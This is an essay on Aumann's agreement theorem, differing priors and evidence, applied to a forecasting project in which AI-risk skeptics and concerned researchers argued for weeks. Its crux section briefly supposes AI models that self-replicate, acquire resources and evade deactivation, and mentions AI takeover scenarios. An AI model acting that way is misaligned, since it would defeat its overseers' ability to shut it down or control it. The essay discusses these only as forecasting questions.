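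The number of samples does not depend on how much the two know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). For a 10% margin and a 10% chance of failure, that expression equals a billion, so the number of samples would have hundreds of millions of digits. So many are needed because, to interpret Bob's message, Alice must sample what Bob might know, and for each sample work out what Bob would have thought Alice might know, and so on back through every earlier round. Aaronson concedes that the procedure is "still not practical". *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) addresses this problem by looking for ways to reach agreement without calculating exact Bayesian posteriors.

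### The random-walk test

The same mathematics can test whether an exchange resembles the ideal. A rational person's probability is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value. Someone who expects tomorrow's conversation to raise their probability should raise it today. Each person's announced opinions should therefore move like an unbiased random walk, and nobody should be able to predict the direction of their own next change.

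A similar rule covers the other person's reply. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice answers 90%. Under Aumann's conditions, she should expect Bob's next number to be 90% on average, whereas most people in her position would be pleased if he came up to 15%. His actual reply might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows.

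Aaronson states this as a rule about Alice's private expectations, which is slightly too strong. In the card game, Alice knows after round 1 that Bob is about to say 1/2, which is higher than her own 1/3. The rule does hold for someone who has heard only the announcements. That person would expect Bob to say 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, which averages to 1/3. If Alice told Bob that he would name a higher number than hers, he would realize that she had heard "1–3" and say 1/3 instead, making her prediction false. Hanson's version of the result, in *We Can't Foresee to Disagree*, includes this condition by stating that two such people cannot *visibly* foresee which of them will give the higher number.

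Ordinary arguments constantly fail this test, because people can predict which way the other person will disagree. In Cowen and Hanson's example, John estimates that a car is six years old and Mary says three. Mary can announce that John's next estimate will be above three, and she will usually be right. Aaronson notes that when someone answers a friend's liberal opinion with a more conservative one, everybody expects the friend's next opinion to be more liberal than that answer. The closest he has seen to the ideal is two mathematicians at a blackboard who argue furiously and, five minutes later, argue just as furiously for each other's positions. In politics, the best he usually sees is each side conceding a point, which he likens to haggling.

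It is harder to apply the test to a single conversation. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that almost any finite series of announcements could be the start of a perfectly rational exchange. The exception is when one person claims certainty and the other does not immediately agree. In one of their examples, two people say 1/4 four times in a row and then both jump to 3/4. Each repetition rules out situations in which the speaker would have been certain, as Alice's second "1/3" did. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis find their result comforting in a time of polarized debate, but the comfort is limited because a possible transcript can still be very improbable. Coincidence is a poor explanation when two people can predict, in one conversation after another, that each will stay on their own side.

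The test is more useful to someone deciding whether to continue an argument. They can ask which way the next hour is likely to change their view. If they expect it to change in a particular direction, they should change it now. If they are sure that nothing the other person could say would change it, they have no reason to keep listening in order to learn.

### Are persistent disagreements dishonest?

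Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement honest if the two people respect each other's abilities and take each other's stated opinions to be sincere best estimates. They call it dishonest if it arises mainly because people break the standards of rationality they apply to others. People can be dishonest in this sense without lying, and Cowen and Hanson think they are usually deceiving themselves.

Cowen and Hanson start from the theorem that truth-seekers with a common prior would not knowingly disagree, so people who do must have different priors or want something besides the truth. They doubt that people are born with a separate prior for every topic, because DNA has too few bits to encode them. But a single inborn belief, that one reasons better than other people, would be enough to cause widespread disagreement. Moods, first impressions and how a question was first framed push opinions in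 random directions, and each person then trusts their own result over everyone else's. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

People criticize self-favoring priors in others. They object when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, or when a manager overrules better-qualified engineers. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most people rely on such priors even though they reject them in principle.

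Cowen and Hanson also estimate how many people are honest truth-seekers by these standards. Suppose one academic in ten thousand were, and each of two million academics had a thousand long conversations with random others. About ten pairs of truth-seekers should then have found each other and stopped disagreeing on topics where self-favoring beliefs matter. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pair, apart perhaps from cult-like or fan-like relationships. They add that academics who accept their argument still disagree, including with each other.

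### Replies that keep the common prior

One reply is that real conversations never meet the theorem's conditions. In *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, Wei Dai argues that common knowledge is a much stricter requirement than it sounds. To learn from a bare number, Alice must know exactly how Bob's evidence would translate into numbers, Bob must know that she knows, and one mistake invalidates the inferences that follow. This is a strong objection to treating the 1982 procedure as a model of conversation, but a weaker one to Cowen and Hanson's argument, because the difficulty of the calculation does not explain people's confidence. As a commenter on Dai's essay pointed out, two people who cannot work out what each other's opinions imply should both say they are unsure.

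Other people may also be biased or dishonest, which would be a reason to discount what they say. Cowen and Hanson accept this in principle but ask what entitles someone to think the other person is the biased one. They list possible signs of self-deception, including self-interest, emotional arousal, inability to give supporting arguments, and unwillingness to consider opposing ones. They admit that self-deceivers could emphasize whichever signs favor them.

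Their inference from what people criticize to what people believe about rationality is also open to question. Someone who objects to the judge objects to confidence without good grounds, and may consistently think that their own confidence has good grounds. Whether it does will vary from one dispute to the next. Surveys of professors and sociologists show that overconfidence is common, which gives anyone in a long disagreement a reason to suspect themselves, but the surveys cannot show that a particular disagreement is dishonest.

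The philosopher Harvey Lederman gives the most thorough reply in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. He points out that Aumann's proof needs more than a shared prior and correct updating. It must also be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes' rule, that they update only on truths, and that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Lederman constructs examples in which two people meet all these standards and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, yet disagree because it is not common knowledge that they meet one of the standards. For instance, two scientists may have the same prior because they had the same training, while one suspects the other's prior is eccentric. When the other announces a probability of 90%, the suspicious one cannot tell how much of that reflects evidence, and reasonably moves only part of the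 way toward it.

Cowen and Hanson argue that mild doubts of this kind can justify only a small disagreement, because if both people think it very likely that the conditions hold, their opinions must still be close. But people on opposite sides of a political or scientific divide often have large suspicions about each other, and some of those are reasonable. Lederman's examples also challenge the conclusion Aaronson drew from his own results, that if long conversations are not the obstacle to agreement, the common prior must be the assumption to give up. Two people can share a prior and still fail to agree because neither can be sure that the other shares it.

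## What happens to agreement when the priors differ?

Aumann's theorem rules out open disagreement only between people who share a prior. People with different priors can disagree openly forever, even if both are honest and reason without mistakes.

A smaller version of the card game shows how. A dealer draws one of six cards, numbered 1 to 6, and tells Alice and Bob whether it is in 1–3 or in 4–6. As before, they want to know the probability that it is a 3 or a 4. Alice thinks all six cards are equally likely. Bob thinks the dealer uses a trick deck, in which the 3 and the 4 each come up twice as often as any other card. Whichever group the dealer names, Alice's posterior is 1/3 and Bob's is 1/2. Both can work out these posteriors before the dealer speaks, so the posteriors are common knowledge, and neither learns anything when the other announces one.

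Only the last step of Aumann's proof fails. Each person's posterior still equals the average probability of the event over the cards that remain publicly possible. But Alice calculates that average with her prior and Bob with his, so the two averages can differ. In the same way, the AI skeptic can stay at 0.12% and the concerned researcher at 20% even when both numbers are common knowledge.

### How much disagreement can slightly different priors cause?

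Hellman (2013), in *Almost Common Priors*, proved that if two people's priors are close, their opinions must also be close when those opinions are common knowledge. Some economists have defended the common prior assumption by warning that a model without it can produce almost any result, but Hellman's proof shows that this is too pessimistic.

Hellman measures how close priors are by their prior distance, which for two people is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities they give to each possible situation. Alice gives every card a probability of 1/6, while Bob gives 1/4 to the 3 and the 4 and 1/8 to each of the others. The differences add up to 1/3, so the distance is 1/6. If two people's posteriors for an event are common knowledge, they can differ by at most the prior distance. Alice's and Bob's posteriors, 1/3 and 1/2, differ by exactly that much. When the distance is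 zero, the posteriors must be equal, which is Aumann's theorem.

This calculation uses the closest pair of priors that could have led to the two people's current opinions, and these may not be the priors they started with. One of Hellman's examples has eight possible situations, which we can again call cards. One person thinks the 7 and the 8 are each one and a half times as likely as any other card. The other thinks each of the cards 5 to 8 is three times as likely as each of the cards 1 to 4. The first then learns which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–8 contains the card, and the second learns whether it is in 1–4 or 5–8. Each now considers all the cards in their group equally likely, just as if both had started with a fair deck. Their prior distance is therefore zero, and they cannot have a disagreement that is common knowledge.

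Hellman's bound also limits betting. If the distance is below one in a billion, two people may have to stake billions of dollars on a bet for both to expect to gain more than a few pennies.

The bound is much less useful when priors differ radically. The prior distance between the skeptic and the concerned researcher is 0.199, so the bound allows a disagreement of 19.9 percentage points, which they already have. Hellman also proved that further information can never increase the prior distance, but this distance covers every possible result, so a particular result can still widen the gap. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 took the pair from 20 points apart to 85.

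### Does shared evidence eventually bring people together?

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who watch the same stream of data indefinitely will come to make the same predictions about its future, even if they began with very different priors. The result requires a condition called absolute continuity. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain it as agreement about which events are possible, however much the two people disagree about how probable those events are.

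The condition can also hold in only one direction. If Bob allows for everything Alice considers possible, Alice can be certain that their predictions will merge. Bob can be certain of this only if Alice allows for everything he considers possible.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates two people who watch the same coin. The first starts by giving heads a probability of 11%, as if they had seen one head and eight tails. The second starts at 89%, as if they had seen eight heads and one tail. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, the first person gives heads a probability of 63.5% on the next flip and the second gives it 64.7%. They still differ more on some harder questions, such as whether the long-run share of heads will exceed a particular value, but their largest disagreement about any future event has fallen from 99 percentage points to 23.

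If the first person were instead certain that the coin landed heads 40% of the time, and the second were certain of 60%, their predictions would never merge. Both would consider any particular series of 600 flips possible, but each would rule out the long-run share of heads that the other expected. If the flips favored one of them, the other would attribute the result to luck, however long the series became.

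Neither the skeptic nor the concerned researcher is certain, so enough evidence that they interpret the same way would bring their probabilities together. At a likelihood ratio of one million, they would be at 99.92% and 99.9996%. That much evidence is hard to get about an event that can happen at most once.

### Small doubts about how to read the evidence

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns predictions about the data. People usually argue about something they must infer from the data, such as whether a policy works. To agree about that, they also need to agree on what the data mean. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, found that tiny doubts about what the data mean can keep people from agreeing even after unlimited evidence.

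Suppose Alice and Bob want to know whether a theory is true, and they watch a long series of experiments that each give a positive or negative result. Alice starts at 1/3 and Bob at 2/3. They have slightly different expectations:

- Alice is 99% sure that the share of positive results will be within half a point of 70% if the theory is true, and within half a point of 30% if it is false.
- Bob is 99% sure that the share will be within half a point of 72% or 28%.
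- Each leaves a 1% chance that the experiments are uninformative, in which case any share is equally likely whether or not the theory is true.

After 100 experiments, 70 of them positive, both are more than 99% sure that the theory is true. 100 experiments are too few to distinguish 70% from 72%, so Bob sees nothing odd. But if the share is still 70% after 100,000 experiments, it is well outside the range Bob expected. He concludes that the experiments were uninformative and goes back to his prior of 2/3, while Alice is almost certain that the theory is true. If the share had been 72%, Bob would have been almost certain and Alice would have gone back to her prior of 1/3. So before the first experiment, each is 99% confident that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

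Reducing the 1% chance or moving 70% and 72% closer together does not remove the problem, as long as the two ranges are narrow enough not to overlap. With unlimited data, people can eventually detect even a tiny difference between the ranges. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that every standard model in which people know exactly how to read the evidence has a nearby version of this kind, in which they are slightly unsure how to read it and their beliefs stay far apart.

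Other kinds of small doubt are harmless, depending on how people respond to surprises. If Bob's expectations follow a bell curve around 72%, he thinks 70% is unlikely if the theory is true but far less likely if it is false, so he still ends up agreeing with Alice. If his expectations have fatter tails, so that he gives more probability to shares far from 72%, a surprising share makes him doubt his interpretation instead. This is often sensible. Inspectors who found radioactive residue at three sites would have strong evidence that a country had a secret nuclear weapons program, but if they found it in every building they visited, they should start to suspect their instruments.

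Few people get 100,000 observations about anything they argue over. Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that when the doubts are small enough, people's opinions will be close for a long time before they separate. That is reassuring for most practical disputes in which people have similar expectations. But if the skeptic and the concerned researcher have very different ideas about what a decade without serious AI accidents would show, they may never agree, even temporarily.

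### What each person expects evidence to do to the other

People with the same prior cannot predict which way new evidence will move either person's estimate. If their priors differ, each can predict which way the other's estimate will move, though still not their own. In Aaronson's quantum computing example, Alice should expect Bob to go from 5% to her 90%, on average, only because they share a prior. If they disagree only because their priors differ, and Bob knows hers, he learns nothing new from her announcement and she should expect him to stay at 5%. If they instead consult a test that is right 90% of the time, she should expect him to end up at about 26%.

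In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) proved the general result that each person expects informative evidence to move the other's opinion, on average, toward their own prior but not past it. The more informative the evidence, the further they expect the other to move. Here, one source of evidence is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first source's results could reproduce the second's.

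The simplest case is a perfect test. The concerned researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of a positive result, which would move the skeptic to 100%, and an 80% chance of a negative one, which would move him to 0%. The researcher therefore expects the skeptic to end up at 20% on average, which is the researcher's own prior. By the same reasoning, the skeptic expects the researcher to end up on average at the skeptic's prior, 0.12%.

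The theorem has a particularly simple form when each person estimates a quantity by taking a weighted average of their prior estimate and a new measurement:

Alice's forecast of Bob's new estimate = (1 − w) × Bob's prior estimate + w × Alice's prior estimate

Here w is the weight Bob puts on the measurement, which is larger when the measurement is more informative. Alice's estimate appears in the formula because she expects the measurement to match it on average. If she expects 2 degrees of warming, Bob expects 4, and w is 1/4, she thinks he will come down to 3.5. If Alice puts the same weight on the measurement, Bob thinks she will go up to 2.5.

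The theorem needs two ordering conditions when there are more than two possible outcomes:

- **The priors.** As we go from lower outcomes to higher ones, the ratio of one person's probability to the other's must never change direction. For instance, Bob might favor each higher outcome more than Alice does, relative to the one below it.
- **The evidence.** It must be possible to rank the results so that a higher result always favors higher outcomes over lower ones.

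To see why the first condition matters, suppose a storm could do no damage, moderate damage or severe damage, scored as 0, 1 and 2. Alice assigns these outcomes probabilities of 45%, 10% and 45%, so her average is 1. Bob assigns them 5%, 85% and 10%, so his average is 1.05. They will learn only whether the damage was severe. If it was, Bob's estimate will rise to 2, and if it wasn't, his estimate will fall to 0.94. Because Alice puts the chance of severe damage at 45%, she expects Bob's estimate to end up at 1.42 on average, which is further from her current estimate than where he started. With only two outcomes, such as catastrophe or no catastrophe, both conditions always hold.

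### The skeptic, the concerned researcher and a 90% test

Suppose the skeptic and the concerned researcher have a test that is right 90% of the time, both when the catastrophe will happen and when it won't. A positive result multiplies each person's odds of catastrophe by 9, and a negative result divides them by 9.

| | Skeptic | Concerned researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 0.12% | 20% |
| Probability they give to a positive result | 10.1% | 26% |
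| Posterior after a positive result | 1.07% | 69.2% |
| Posterior after a negative result | 0.013% | 2.7% |

To forecast the skeptic's opinion, the researcher combines the skeptic's two possible posteriors with her own probabilities for the two results:

0.26 × 1.07% + 0.74 × 0.013% ≈ 0.29%

The skeptic does the reverse:

0.101 × 69.2% + 0.899 × 2.7% ≈ 9.4%

The researcher therefore expects the skeptic to rise only from 0.12% to 0.29%, which is less than 1% of the gap between their probabilities. The skeptic expects the researcher to fall from 20% to 9.4%, more than half the gap. Both apply the same likelihood ratios, so the skeptic is no more stubborn than the researcher, but those ratios move a probability near zero by fewer percentage points than they move one near 20%. A positive result would raise the skeptic only to about 1%, whereas a negative result, which the skeptic is 90% sure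 will occur, would lower the researcher by 17 points.

If we convert the expected probabilities to odds, the asymmetry disappears. The researcher expects the skeptic's odds to rise by a factor of 2.4, and the skeptic expects the researcher's odds to fall by the same factor. The two factors are equal for any test that is equally reliable in both directions.

A more accurate test would persuade the skeptic more, but even with 99% accuracy, the researcher should expect the skeptic to reach only 2.2% on average, and with 99.9% accuracy, about 11%.

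Kartik and colleagues also proved that, under the same conditions, both people expect the gap to narrow on average. There can still be a serious risk that it widens. The researcher thinks there is a 26% chance of a positive result, which would leave them 68 points apart instead of 20.

### Do people expect others to update this way?

In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) tested the theorem on about 600 Americans recruited online in 2024. Participants read factual statements, for example that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair and nails, and gave the probability that each was true. They then received a hint that was right either 65% or 90% of the time and gave a new probability.

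About a third of the participants did only this, for twelve statements. Another third did it for six statements and then made forecasts about six more. For each forecast, they gave their own prior for the statement, learned the prior of a group of earlier participants, and predicted that group's average posterior without knowing which hints its members had received. The remaining participants made similar forecasts about individuals, but knew which hint each had received. Some participants could win a $10 bonus, and more accurate answers improved their chances.

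When forecasters' priors were within 5 points of the group's, the change they expected averaged about 5 points with the 90% hints and was not significantly different from zero with the 65% hints. This is close to what the theory predicts for people who share a prior.

When the priors differed, forecasters expected the group to move closer to them, by an average of 12 points with the weaker hints and 17 points with the stronger ones. They were right about the direction but gave too little weight to the quality of the hints. A perfect Bayesian with a prior of 20%, facing a group with a prior of 70%, would expect the group to move 4 points closer with the weaker hints and 30 points closer with the stronger ones. The forecasters expected a clear benefit from better hints only when the two priors were more than 40 points apart. They expected almost no benefit on three politically charged statements,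 including one about US foreign aid.

The main reason is that people underestimated how much others would respond to hints. Where Bayes' rule implied a probability 10 points higher, participants' own answers were only about 6 points higher on average, and they predicted that other people's would be only about 4 points higher. On the political statements, they also overestimated how attached others were to their priors. Agranov and Detkova fitted a formula in which a perfect Bayesian gives the prior and the new evidence a weight of 1 each. On political statements, people gave their prior a weight of about 0.52 and the hint 0.39, but forecasters expected 0.74 and 0.30. Three statements are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that people may give up on political opponents too early.

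Participants who claimed to be certain, giving a probability of 0% or 100%, also became less confident when they received a hint that contradicted them. Their confidence in their original answer fell to an average of 63%. About three-quarters of those who had reported certainty chose a bet that paid $11 if they were right over a guaranteed $10, so they weren't just using the word "certain" carelessly. It seems that people who say they are certain seldom have the absolute certainty that would stop opinions from merging.

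The groups' priors ranged from 10% to 100%, so the experiment does not show how well people would predict the response of someone whose prior is 0.12%. If the concerned researcher used the average forecast and expected a 90% test to bring the skeptic 17 points closer, she would be too optimistic by a factor of about 100.

### Can different priors both be rational?

So far we have assumed that two reasonable people can start from different priors. Aaronson asks what caused the priors to differ, which leads back to genes. Hanson (2006) argues about what follows from that in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*.

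Hanson imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite, and who attribute their disagreement to different priors. Suppose they learn that their priors differ because one inherited a gene for optimism and the other a gene for pessimism, both by chance. The size of the universe had no influence on who got which gene, so neither astronomer has any reason to trust their own prior over the other's.

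To make this precise, Hanson gives each person a *pre-prior*, which describes what they would believe before learning which priors they and everyone else had received. The main requirement, called pre-rationality, is

pre-prior probability of an event, given everyone's priors = own prior probability of the event

A person should be able to get from the pre-prior to their actual prior just by learning who received which prior. Someone whose prior differs from other people's must therefore believe something odd about where it came from. They must think that their own prior would have been different only if the facts had been more or less likely to be different too, and that other people's priors add no information about the facts once they know their own. Ordinary genetic inheritance does not favor one person in this way, and Hanson thinks the same is true of how children pick up beliefs from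 the adults around them. Two people who agree that their priors came from such a process must therefore have the same prior.

Hanson's later essay *Rationality Requires Common Priors* gives the more vivid example of discovering that someone randomly changed your prior a few minutes ago with a brain probe. You would probably want to change it back.

A defender of different priors can reply that nobody can check every part of their thinking against something more basic, and that the beliefs we use to judge whether a prior has a good origin depend on priors too. Hanson's framework illustrates the difficulty, because it does not require people to share a pre-prior. If the two astronomers fall back on their pre-priors, they may still disagree, and we could then ask where the pre-priors came from.

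Hanson's argument also applies only to differences that do not come from information. A geologist may be unable to explain a feel for rocks that came from thirty years of fieldwork, but unlike an inherited temperament, that feel is connected to the facts.

The case for permitting more than one rational prior starts from the rules of probability. They require a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other and to change by Bayes' rule, but many different priors satisfy both requirements. In the mortality example, statistics settled which prior to use. There are no such statistics for an event that has never happened, and starting from a neutral prior may not settle the choice, because there can be several ways of being neutral. Suppose a factory cuts square tiles with sides of up to 2 centimeters, and we know nothing else about them. If every length is equally likely, the probability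 that a tile's side is under 1 centimeter is 1/2. If every area is equally likely, it is 1/4. Both assumptions seem neutral, and nothing in the description favors one over the other.

Some Bayesians have defended the freedom to start from different priors by arguing that shared evidence will eventually make the starting point irrelevant. Acemoglu and colleagues' results weaken that defense, since people who are slightly unsure how to read the evidence may continue to disagree. The results do not show that either person was irrational to begin with.

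The permissive view seems right about unprecedented events such as an AI catastrophe, because nobody has found a rule that picks out one correct prior for them. But Hanson's argument still limits how confident people can be. The skeptic can start at 0.12% and the researcher at 20% without either making a mistake, but neither can treat their own starting number as evidence that the other's is wrong. If either finds that their number mostly reflects their temperament, such as the skeptic's calm or the researcher's anxiety, they should give it less weight.

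## What happened when AI risk skeptics and concerned researchers argued for weeks?

The skeptic's 0.12% and the concerned researcher's 20% come from a 2023 project in which two groups of 11 people argued for eight weeks about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict important events, organized the project after an earlier attempt at persuasion had largely failed.

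The earlier attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The organizers brought together domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records on short-term questions) and rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the difference was much larger for AI. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

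Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months shared with a dozen other topics was too little time to absorb them. So the institute tried again with fewer people, a single topic and much more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports the results.

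### How the exchange worked

The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They had also stood out for their written reasoning and willingness to collaborate. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organizers expected this group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, and found its first members by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work and also funded this project.

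Before arguing, the skeptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Staff moderated about 35 of the calls and stepped in on the forum when an exchange became combative. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

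### What moved the forecasts?

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and the ratio of their odds fell from 333 to 208. Almost all of the change in percentage points came from the concerned side. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it is unclear whether they became more worried.

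Fifteen of the 22 participants changed their forecasts, not counting typo corrections. That is a larger share than the 34% of scholars who reported shifting their beliefs in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. But their reasons often had little to do with their opponents' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three cited how policymakers and the public reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, and one of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more likely. A fourth went from 65% to 55% after forum discussions and forecasting exercises drew attention to scenarios in which AI takes over without killing everyone. A fifth had found the record of extinctions caused by early humans less bleak than expected, and the sixth gave no reason.

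Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. One went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of concern about a period in which AI systems have growing control over people but are not yet clearly superior. Another raised their forecast after discussing whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek power and resources, but later lowered it to below where it started because new regulation seemed likely to slow the technology.

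One skeptic, who started with a forecast of one in 100 million, rediscovered the random-walk test. This participant guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward. That meant the forecast was already too low, so the skeptic multiplied it by ten. The skeptic later multiplied it by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

### Did the two sides understand each other?

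Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap. The simplest is that participants had not engaged enough or did not understand each other.

To check whether each side understood the other, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The lists matched well. Skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical, and concerned participants listed the same points when summarizing the skeptics' case. Skeptics could explain that nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI systems reliably pursue human goals, that progress has been faster than predicted, and that competition discourages caution. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, although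 some on both sides still felt misunderstood.

The report's summary calls this "moderate evidence" against the misunderstanding explanation, while its conclusion calls it strong. Moderate seems right, because the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched, and a person can list an argument without appreciating its force. The project was also a better test of whether the skeptics would change their minds than of whether the concerned group would, since the skeptics spent more than twice as long on it and only they had assigned reading on the other side's case.

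### How to measure a crux

The next explanation is that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, the right short-term questions would show where they disagreed, and learning the answers would eventually bring their views together. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for questions. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour.

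For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it was. Together with their overall forecast, these figures imply a probability of catastrophe if the answer is no. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate two measures, both based on the logarithmic score, which rates a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened.

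The *value of information* is how much a person expects their own score to improve from learning the answer. If someone moves from an old probability q to a new probability p, and p is right, the expected improvement is

gain = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is the average of the gain after a yes and the gain after a no, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, their forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, the gains are 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the value of information is

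0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to the same person. The question is therefore worth about 2% as much, which was a good score in this study.

The *value of discrimination* is how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. Their disagreement is what Alice would gain by adopting Bob's probability if he is right, plus what Bob would gain by adopting hers if she is right. The sum simplifies to

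disagreement = difference between their probabilities × log(ratio of their odds)

so it reflects both the gap in percentage points and the ratio of the odds. To find the average disagreement after the answer, the researchers needed a single probability of a yes. They used the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which is the square root of their product.

In the report's example, Alice is 99% sure that AI will reach human-level general intelligence, and Bob is 1% sure. She puts the probability of doom at 60% and he puts it at 1%, so their disagreement is 1.28. If such an AI arrives, Bob also moves to 60% and the disagreement vanishes. If it doesn't, Bob falls to 0.4%, Alice stays at 60%, and the disagreement grows to about 1.53. Alice's odds of 99 to 1 and Bob's of 1 to 99 combine to even odds, so the average disagreement afterwards is about 0.77. The value of discrimination is 0.52,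 or 40% of their original disagreement.

### The best shared crux

No real question came close to 40%. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Some version of this question would do the most to reduce disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

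The researchers illustrate its effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current forecast of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Probability of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

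Their combined probability of a yes is 22%, so the expected gap afterwards is 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure, the question removes 5.35% of their disagreement. (The report gives the new gap as 21.48 points, which is the old gap reduced by 5.35%.)

Even this small effect depends on whose probabilities we use. Yael cannot expect her own forecast to fall on average, and she expects Blake's to barely move, so by her 31.5% chance of a yes, the gap should stay at 22.7 points. By Blake's 15%, it should shrink to 20.9. The predicted narrowing comes from averaging the two. A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart, and a no would bring them closer only because Yael would become less worried, so the narrowing has little to do with the two moving toward each other.

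A yes would move the median skeptic more than it would move Blake, from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic gave a yes only a 1% chance. This is partly arithmetic. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% would be contradicting themselves if they thought there was more than a 10% chance of it ending up above 1%, so no question about the next few years could be expected to move the typical skeptic very far.

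Apart from this question, the groups had little in common. The skeptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group's was whether prominent alignment researchers would become less worried. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Riley, a concerned participant, would move from a risk estimate of 30% to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, and to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. Because both thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, learning the answer would be expected to increase disagreement by about 10%.

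Six other questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI models before release. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement does not come from different expectations about 2030. That holds for the questions they tried one at a time, but they did not ask how people would react to several surprising events happening together.

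### Near agreement over a thousand years

The groups also disagreed about the more distant future. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a world in which people in the typical country rate their lives below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
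| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. The last row implies that the skeptics see a 30% chance of a bad outcome and the concerned group a 40% chance. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), based on an interview with Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, took this to mean that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

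Much of the agreement, though, comes from broadening the set of outcomes as well as extending the deadline. The groups' odds of existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of 208. For the broader set of outcomes, their odds differ by a factor of about 6.5 by the same date and about 1.6 over a thousand years. The skeptics' higher estimates for the broader set came mostly from outcomes short of extinction. They gave a 4% chance, twice the concerned group's figure, to people misusing AI to create a miserable world, such as a global surveillance state. But their median for AI deliberately wiping out humanity by 2100 was about 0.02%, compared with the concerned group's 12%.

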